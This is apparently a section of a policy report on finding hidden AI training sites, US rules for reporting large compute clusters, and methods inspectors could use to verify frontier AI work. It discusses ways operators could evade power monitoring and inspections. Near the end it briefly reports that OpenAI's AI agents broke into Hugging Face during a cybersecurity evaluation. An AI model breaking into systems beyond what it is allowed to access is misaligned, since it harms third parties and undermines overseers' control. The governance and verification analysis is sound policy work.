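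A site that could complete a 10^26 run in three months would be about twice that size, so an observer could probably recognize it if nobody had tried to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 H100e could finish the run in about 20 days. There may also be enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

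Parshall is more optimistic about finding hidden sites within the United States. He considers an operator trying to complete 10^27 operations within two years, which would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW with cooling. The operator could hide the chips most safely behind the electricity meter of a much larger customer. If the chips would attract notice by drawing more than a fifth of the host's power, the host would have to use at least 150 MW. Only about fifty US industrial sites use that much, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit them all.

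Utilities already have some practice at finding hidden electricity use. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to track down the thieves. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW, about a thousandth of what his hidden training site would need.

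An operator could instead divide the work among many small sites, if it had a training method that tolerates slow connections. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 131 sites with 16 H100s each, and that about 235,000 US businesses use enough power to hide one. Inspectors choosing among those businesses at random would need about 2,650 visits a year to have a good chance of finding at least one site within two years:

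1 − (1 − 131 ÷ 235,000)^5,300 = about 95 percent

US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so inspections on that scale are feasible. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year.

These results assume that the government can trust its electricity data and wants to find the site. A state hiding its own project could order the utility to falsify records, or give the site its own power plant. Parshall leaves off-grid power out of his analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring. Foreign observers would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence and informants.

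Putting a site underground would hide most of what satellites can see once it is finished, but not its construction. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity, but they have to be near the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would probably do better with an underground or disguised industrial site than with an undersea one, and that an undersea site would be easiest to spot during construction and maintenance.

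## What must US operators tell the government about large clusters?

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a US company to tell the government where its large AI clusters are or how much computing they can do. President Joe Biden created such a requirement in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Officials can still learn the location and electrical capacity of most large campuses from permits and utility filings, much as outsiders do. But operators don't have to tell officials how many chips a campus has, who uses the chips or what runs on them.

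### The 2023 order

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most capable models had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Commerce was supposed to define a large cluster. Until it did, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

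- its machines stood together in a single data center
- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) linked them, directly or through one another
- its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI

The duty to report a cluster fell on whoever had the hardware. At Abilene that would be Oracle, which owns the chips, and arguably not OpenAI, which uses them. An owner didn't have to name its customers or describe their work. Model developers filled part of this gap because they had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, but they weren't expressly required to say where the run took place.

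Another clause told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed such a rule, according to Mobile World Live.

The order drew its authority to demand reports on models and clusters from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether US industry can support the national defense. Commerce used that authority to send companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

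The survey went to companies that Commerce had identified as developing or planning to develop the most capable models, according to the department's later notice in the Federal Register (2024). A company that only rented out chips may not have received it. Commerce treated the answers as confidential, so the public doesn't know which clusters companies reported, or whether they reported any.

### What Commerce wanted to change

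In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to replace the one-time survey with regular reports. The process would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it planned, within six months, to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the threshold. It would also report any it had started or acquired that quarter.
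2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter. After seven such quarters in a row, it could stop.

The bureau also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded some older or slower systems. It also proposed dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so two buildings, or even two distant campuses, might have counted as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. The bureau didn't specify in the proposal whether the 300 Gbit/s applied to each machine's connection or to the whole link between buildings. The difference matters because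 a long-distance fiber line can easily carry more than 300 Gbit/s in total while giving each machine only a tiny part of that.

The proposal applied to US companies and their foreign branches, so a cluster that an American company owned in Malaysia could have counted too.

The proposed rule was much more specific about models than about clusters. The bureau's questions had to address four topics, including the security of training runs and the results of safety tests. The list did not mention a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required companies to report both. The bureau could have asked about them anyway, since the list was a minimum.

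### Which sites the threshold would catch

The number of clusters above 10^20 operations per second depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, so the threshold is:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100e

An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold doubles to about 101,000 chips. The order didn't specify the format, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out at the time. The 2024 proposal didn't either, but it excluded sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the speed on Nvidia's data sheets, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

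Nvidia's newer chips make the problem worse because they can also do 4-bit arithmetic, at about twice their 8-bit speed. If a "theoretical maximum" means the fastest format a chip offers, a cluster of those chips would reach the threshold at only 25,000 H100e.

The table applies each version to the US sites on Epoch AI's June list. The power column assumes the chips used in Colossus 2's first cluster, and the last column excludes the delayed Cedar Rapids campus.

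| Format counted | Threshold (H100e) | IT power (MW) | US sites above it, end of May 2026 | Projected for early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 87 | 20 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 44 | 29 | 37 |
| 4-bit, where chips offer it | 25,000 | 22 | Up to 33 | Up to 40 |

Operators would therefore have to report eight of the sites in the last column if the rule meant 8-bit arithmetic but not if it meant 16-bit. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch AI has found many more sites since June. But a site isn't always one cluster, and an owner with several small buildings might have argued under the 2023 order that each was a separate data center. That argument wouldn't have exempted Oracle, because a single building at Abilene has 127,000 H100e, enough to exceed the threshold in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

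The threshold covered far fewer sites when Biden's order was in force. When Commerce published its proposal in September 2024, Epoch AI lists only two US sites above the 8-bit threshold, Colossus 1 and a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. It lists six by the day Trump revoked the order. Colossus 2 now has more than 20 times the threshold's computing capacity. Any new rule would need a way to raise the threshold, unless the government wants reports on a growing number of sites.

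Even so, few companies would have to file. At the end of May, 29 US sites were above the 8-bit line. Epoch AI names the chip owners at 28 of them, and those owners are eight companies. Google had 12 of the sites and Microsoft had five. Commerce estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

The cluster threshold would have missed some sites capable of a reportable training run. A developer willing to spend 90 days on 10^26 operations could use a cluster less than half the size of the 8-bit threshold. If the run were slightly larger, the developer would have had to report it, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

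### The end of the duty

Commerce accepted comments on its proposal until October 11, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. The order he signed that day revoked dozens of earlier orders, including the one on AI, for which it gave no separate reason (Federal Register, 2025). In March, a letter to Congress confirmed the revocation (White House, 2025).

On December 19, 2024, a month before the revocation, five senators introduced a bill that would have put a similar definition into law. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defined a "covered data center" by the same 10^20 operations per second and would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would also have required Commerce to recommend updates to the bill's definition of a frontier model at least every two years. The bill expired with that Congress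 two weeks later.

### What officials can learn from other rules

The rules and agreements that remain were mostly designed for other purposes. The table shows what each one tells a government about a site.

| Source | Location | Size | User | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier developers | No | No | Names the developer, not its sites | Safety practices and serious incidents |
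| Export licenses, for overseas sites | Yes | Number of chips | Usually | Sometimes |
| Federal energy surveys | Of power plants | Generating capacity | No | No |
| Utility and grid filings | Usually | Megawatts | Sometimes | No |
| Air permits | Yes | Generators and turbines | Seldom | No |
| Voluntary federal model testing | No | No | Names the developer, not its sites | What a model can do |
| White House Accord | No | No | Names the developer, not its sites | Internal safety controls |

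California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws regulate developers, so Amazon doesn't have to report its New Carlisle data center to California just because Anthropic trains models there. California might learn about a particular site after an incident, but it has no list of sites beforehand.

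Under US export controls, a company that needs a license to ship advanced AI chips abroad has to tell the Commerce Department how many it is sending, where they are going and who will use them. Commerce can add conditions, such as security measures and regular reports. The US government may therefore have a more exact chip count for a campus in Abu Dhabi than for one in Texas.

Electricity data are better for finding sites than for learning what they do. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, publishes the location and capacity of grid-connected power plants of one megawatt or more, which can include a plant beside a campus. It also collects utilities' sales figures, but by broad customer groups such as homes and factories. State utility commissions see the contracts for some campuses, often with the customer's name or the price blacked out.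 NERC's draft reliability standards would add data only on the electrical behavior of large sites.

The federal government's newest arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The tests can show what a finished model can do, but taking part doesn't require a developer to disclose where it trained the model.

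The White House Accord, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, covers how they manage their own risks. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor may well learn where a company trains its models, but none of this requires anyone to give the government a list of sites. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own the chips at three of the five largest campuses, aren't among the six.

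### The bills of 2026

The main AI and data-center bills of 2026 would not restore the duty to report clusters. Some would regulate developers, and others would make data centers disclose their electricity and water use.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the most detailed disclosure bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in July. According to King & Spalding's analysis, it would cover every data center that demands 25 MW or more of power, whether or not it does AI work. Operators would report each year on electricity, water and backup power, and owners of new sites would file estimates at least 180 days before opening. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports. An operator that knowingly failed to report could pay up to $100,000 a day.

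House members have proposed similar rules. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would require the EIA to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including their owners (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, 2026). Companies that withheld or misreported this information could be fined up to $1 million a day. A narrower bill from Representative Nanette Barragán would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the EPA every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

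Although these bills are about resources, their thresholds are close to the ones that matter for AI. If cooling and other overhead add 20 to 40 percent to IT power, a 50 MW site with the chips in Colossus 2's first cluster has 41,000 to 48,000 H100e, just under the old 8-bit threshold. A 25 MW site has 21,000 to 24,000 H100e, about enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Warner's bill could therefore give the government a fairly complete list of sites where such a run could happen, along with many data centers that do no AI work.

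The list would be much less useful for measuring computing capacity, because sites differ widely in computing per megawatt and none of these bills, as described, would require operators to report how many chips they have. As chips improve, a site at the 50 MW power threshold can hold a more powerful cluster each year, while a cluster at the compute threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs less and less electricity.

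Under other proposals, the government would learn about sites earlier or in less detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* would require disclosure before a company develops an AI data center, and lists steps such as buying land, contracting for high-voltage power and starting to grade the ground. Companies often take those steps many months before they install any chips. Senator Dick Durbin's March Senate bill (2026) would have operators report to states or a federal agency. AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) lists a July bill for a Commerce Department survey of the resources data centers consume.

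The bills on frontier developers would mostly require information about models. The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Commerce could order such a company to stop training a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill sets up no system for verifying compliance, and officials would find it hard to check for themselves if they didn't know where the company's clusters were.

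An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department's AI center rely on audit reports and on public or volunteered information. It also calls for a report on data center security. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, so the government could end up with a single set of federal reports on developers but still no list of clusters.

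Warner's Secure AI Act would create a public registry of frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. It defines frontier models by their capabilities and sets no compute threshold. The registry would cover the models but not the sites where developers train them.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. King & Spalding expected Warner's bills to fail before the session ended, though the ideas could return in 2027.

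### The case for an early-warning register

The Commerce Department justified its 2024 proposal mainly on defense grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) says the rule would help the department assess defense-relevant frontier AI capabilities. The proposal says the government needs to know how many companies have the hardware to build advanced models so that it can decide whether to support their development. The government also wanted to prepare in case enemies used such models to develop weapons.

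A register would give officials information that satellite images can't. It would list each cluster's computing power, which outsiders have to estimate, and would include sites of around 44 MW, many of which outsiders miss. Owners would also have to report clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. Because most large campuses take more than six months to build, officials would usually get this notice well after construction had started, but often before the chips arrived.

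Registering clusters would also be useful if training runs keep getting more efficient. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law requiring a report on each run above that threshold would have missed most of them. But Anthropic was using more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Developers that use less compute per model can still need large clusters for experiments and for serving users, and the owners would have to report those clusters.

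A register could also help in an emergency. If a storm or an attack disabled a campus, officials could use the register to find out how much computing capacity the country had lost and which owners might have chips to spare. They wouldn't know who was using the site unless the register also recorded users, which the 2023 order didn't require.

### The objections

The legal basis of the 2023 order was open to challenge. The Defense Production Act authorizes the president to collect information for studies of the industrial base, and Commerce argued that defense companies would soon depend on advanced AI. Critics could reply that Congress intended the law for goods like steel and ammunition, and that permanent quarterly reports on safety tests amount to regulating AI without a vote. This argument is stronger against the reports on models than against the reports on clusters, because how much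 computing capacity the country has, and where, is a fairly ordinary question about industrial capacity. A new law would settle the matter. It would also last longer, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day and the Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the proposal's use of compute thresholds. Compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, as the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests. But for a cluster, the government wants to know the computing capacity itself. The threshold could still be badly chosen or go out of date.

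Companies would have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because a rival that knew how many chips a company planned to install in the next six months could adjust its own orders and releases. Commerce acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. This rule doesn't protect the information from hackers, so it is a little surprising that the proposal had companies send their first notice by email.

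The reporting burden looks small. Commerce estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among the eight known owners of sites above the 8-bit line, that is 625 hours each, less than a third of one employee's working year. The work could grow if officials asked many follow-up questions, but it would still cost very little compared with a $38 billion campus.

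The strongest objection to a register is that attackers could use it to choose targets. They can already find the largest campuses from news reports and satellite images, so a list of addresses would help them more with smaller sites. Exact chip counts would also help them decide which sites to hit first. Confidential reports are safer than the public ones that some members of Congress now want. Under Warner's bill, the government would publish each site's backup power capacity and how much fuel it stores, which an attacker could use to estimate how long the site could run without the grid.

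## Could inspectors oversee frontier AI at a few known sites?

Inspectors could count the chips at a few known sites, but the tools for checking what those chips compute are not ready. Inspecting only a few sites would also miss most AI compute, since the five largest campuses hold about an eighth of the world's total. Covering half of it would probably take more than 100 sites. Site inspections look more useful as a check on what AI companies report than as a complete system of oversight.

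### Why hardware is easier to govern than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably take them back. Chips are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. The paper lists four properties that make compute a practical target for rules:

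| Property | Why it helps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a lot of power | Large sites |
| Excludable | Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them | Control of the chips, at a site of any size |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and look up their speed | Access to the chips or to sales records |
| Made by few suppliers | One company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML makes | Chip supply |

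Only the first property depends mainly on large sites. If companies spread their chips over hundreds of smaller buildings, outsiders would have more trouble finding them, but TSMC would still know how many it had made. A gigawatt campus would be as visible as before even if many new chipmakers appeared and made the supply chain harder to watch.

Sastry and colleagues thought regulation was feasible partly because there were so few big sites, citing an estimate of about 140 data centers above 100 MW in 2023. They write that a government could use control over compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. The 19 authors disagree about which of these uses would be desirable.

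### What inspectors could do at a site

The methods below run roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Where the chips are and who owns them | In use for export licenses |
| Counting chips | Whether the declaration is true | Existing practice, by visit or live video |
| Metering power | How hard the chips are working | Meters exist, but matching power to declared work is a research problem |
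| Tapping the network | Whether undeclared results left the site | A detailed design, with prototypes of some parts |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether the declared work produced the model | A proposal with unsolved steps |
| Checks built into chips | What each chip ran | Basic security features exist, but their use for verification is a proposal |
| Resident inspectors | Whether anyone tampers with equipment or moves it | Long practice in nuclear safeguards |

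Declarations and counts need no new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two remote ways of checking a site, video inspections and live walkthroughs directed by an auditor, as "relatively established". It also rates both as relatively invasive, though video inspections only during setup.

An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. A campus with the capacity of Colossus 2, if it used only the chips in that site's first cluster, would have about 8,100 standard Nvidia racks. Moving 1.5 percent of them to a secret site would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. An inspector who checked 200 declared racks at random would have a good chance of finding at least one missing:

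1 − (1 − 0.015)^200 = about 95 percent

Inspectors could use power meters to confirm that a campus was idle, but they would have trouble detecting a small undeclared run at a busy one. At Colossus 2, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would stand out only if the operator's declared work accounted for more than 98.5 percent of the campus's capacity. Someone still has to work out how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem.

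Network taps could provide more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the lines between a data center and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
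3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspector.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same result.

With 3,200 random checks, an inspector would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of traffic volume. The design also lets each side watch the other's equipment through passive splitters in the optical fiber, so neither has to trust a chip the other might have tampered with.

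Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other researchers have built prototypes of a related device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. But the tap would detect the results of secret work leaving the building, not the work itself, and it would need cameras or guards to make sure all traffic passed through it. The fourth step is also difficult because an AI model can give slightly different outputs when it repeats the same computation, a problem the design leaves for other researchers to solve.

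The idea of re-running training to check it comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this plan, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that explains each snapshot. The two sides would then securely check whether following the transcript produces that snapshot. If a forbidden run used 1.5 percent of the chips at a campus, a random sample of about 200 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

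Shavit presented this as an outline with open problems. By 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and owners might not be able to add those features. Baker and colleagues say one remaining problem is recognizing data and code that a developer has designed to fool the check.

Checks built into the chips could eventually be the most precise. Many chips already have features that stop them from running altered system software or that protect data in use. Baker and colleagues think such features could log what a chip does for confidential analysis, but inspectors would first have to be sure that no supplier had hidden a weakness in them. Owners might also have to replace insecure chips. At Epoch AI's rate, new servers and networks for a campus the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $32 billion.

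Resident inspectors could start work much sooner. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work. Inspectors with constant access could watch for tampering and, as a last resort, make sure the operator cut the power. They couldn't look at a chip and tell what it was computing, so they would depend on the other methods or on people who knew what was running. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use and staff interviews relatively simple, but both could fail if only a few loyal people knew about a violation.

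In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. The situation seems similar at the end of 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Governments could verify a shutdown with a power meter, but they would need the unfinished tools to check that a campus still serving users wasn't training anything forbidden.

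### How many sites and owners would have to be covered?

Regulators could try to oversee a given share of the world's AI compute through its owners or its sites. The table compares the two approaches, using owner counts for chips sold by the end of 2025 and site counts for late November 2026.

| Share of world AI compute | Owners | Sites | Compute left outside (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 12–39 | 22–33 million |
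| 50% | 3 or 4 | 110–130 | 15–22 million |
| 90% | About 24 | 250–400 | 3–4.4 million |

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the five largest owners together have 71 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take another 19 companies if they averaged 1 percent each. That average is a guess, but few of the remaining owners can be much larger. SpaceXAI, one of the biggest of them, has about 3 percent. Chinese companies have a little over 5 percent, so rules that didn't apply to them could cover at most 95 percent.

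The site counts are based on the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which have 15,700 MW of IT power and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute. If computing capacity per megawatt is about the same everywhere, a quarter of the world's compute corresponds to 8,500 MW. The five largest campuses have 4,400 MW. The other sites average 120 MW and none has more than 636 MW, so reaching 8,500 MW would take between 7 and 34 more sites. The number is probably near the lower end, because inspectors would start with the largest.

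To cover half of the world's compute, inspectors would need access to all 99 sites listed by Epoch AI and another 1,400 MW at unlisted sites. That is 14 more sites if they average 100 MW, or 27 if they average 50 MW. Covering 90 percent would take 15,000 MW beyond the listed sites, or 150 to 300 unlisted sites. The number of sites needed to cover half is very uncertain, because the listed sites' share of world compute, estimated at 46 percent, could be anything from 30 to 79 percent. At 30 percent, inspectors would need to cover about 200 sites to reach half, and at 79 percent, as few as 14 might be enough.

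Owners are easier to find than sites, since researchers have already traced most of the world's AI chips to particular companies. A sensible regulator would start with the owners and have them list their sites.

Even 90 percent coverage would leave three million H100e uninspected. If those chips were in suitable clusters, they could complete about 140 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time, each in 90 days. But they would belong to many owners, so one developer would struggle to gather enough of them for a large research program without anyone noticing.

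### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Shavit modeled the plan partly on nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power plants or bombs, much as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations with measurements, cameras and visits. The agency covers about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so a few hundred data centers should be manageable.

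Nuclear history also shows the danger of inspecting only known sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a standard agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, though joining is voluntary for states. An AI agency would probably need similar access from the start.

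The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in other ways. An inspector can measure enriched uranium years later because it stays enriched, but a chip keeps no lasting evidence of last month's work unless someone arranged to record it. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount doesn't change, while the compute needed for a given AI ability shrinks every year. An employee or a hacker can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with uranium.

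The NPT also places the fewest obligations on the most powerful states. The United States and China are two of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, so they don't have to open all their nuclear sites to the IAEA. AI inspections would have to cover those two countries first. The START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, are a closer precedent. They show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but also that inspections can end quickly. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty in 2023.

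### Small clusters, better algorithms and aging thresholds

A 19 MW site can complete a training run as large as most of Anthropic's 2026 runs within three months, so inspectors who visited only the largest campuses could miss a frontier model. They could also visit smaller sites, but better algorithms would keep lowering the size they need to include. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 21,700 H100e today would take 7,200 next year and 2,400 the year after. Satellite searches already become unreliable at around 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute requirement falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first, while inspections of known sites and tracking of new chips can keep working at a higher cost.

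Inspectors at the largest sites could partly oversee frontier AI, because new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Shavit argues that these are the abilities society most needs time to adapt to. Suppose a model first takes 650,000 H100e, one outside guess for Anthropic's next large run. If the requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, a site with 21,700 H100e could train an equally capable model after about three years. Oversight of the largest sites could give governments those three years to prepare, but it couldn't permanently stop others from gaining the ability.

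Rules also need a threshold that separates large AI work from the rest. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly. For example, the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the older BLOOM despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker also noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number.

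A fixed threshold can catch too many models as well as too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Many of these models will probably be well behind the frontier by then. A threshold of 10^26 would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

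Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) agrees that thresholds need updating, but defends them as one tool among many, to use alongside tests of what a model can do. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since neither would rely on compute alone. For site inspections, a threshold mainly determines which buildings to visit, so a poor one wastes some visits or misses some sites. A poor threshold does more harm when it determines which models are exempt from safety rules altogether.

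### What counts as training?

A rule based on training compute is hard to apply when developers can improve a model in other ways. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold, whose training record would look harmless, may match one trained above it if the user gives it much more compute for each task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and can adapt an existing model with typically less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally.

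Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because an operator could truthfully say that many of its chips were running inference while they helped create a stronger model. Inspectors would then need to know where the outputs went.

Baker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing to oversee every large-scale use of AI chips, whether for training or deployment. By large-scale they mean thousands of high-end chips working for months. But inspectors would then be checking computers that serve millions of people, and the operator would have to keep some record of users' conversations for possible checks. Companies and their customers might reasonably refuse this.

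### Secrets and power

Inspectors could steal or leak a developer's secrets, including the model itself, since even a very large model fits on a portable drive. Technical methods such as hashing would protect secrets best, because they could let inspectors check claims without seeing the data behind them, but these methods are also the least ready. A resident inspector could start next month but would learn the layout of the campus, its weak points and probably some of the staff's working methods. Companies might accept that from their own government but would be much less willing to accept it from a team that included officials from a rival country.

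Oversight could also give too much power to whoever controlled it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of its tools for enforcement. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing which hardware the controls cover. These limits would give a regulator less opportunity to abuse its powers, but would also cause it to miss more small projects.

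### Risks after training

Inspecting a training site does little to control a finished model. Anyone who obtains a copy can move it elsewhere, and Shavit acknowledges that people could run copies on consumer hardware undetected.

A model can also cause harm while being used inside the company that made it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The nonprofit evaluator METR later investigated the incident. Checking the number of chips and the size of every training run would not have warned an inspector about the break-in.

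Sastry and colleagues agree that governments will need rules on how people use AI, but argue that these wouldn't be enough to prevent the worst harms. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a dangerous model, and the damage can spread far beyond the place where someone uses it, as with a design for a new pathogen. Overseeing development lets regulators act before copies exist, but only if they can identify which models are dangerous, which they can't do by counting chips.

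### Overseeing companies instead

Inspectors inside an AI company can learn things that they could not learn by inspecting a building. In 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

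The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to help from AI. A regulator who watched only the company's campuses would have missed the acceleration, because the main cause was not an increase in chips.

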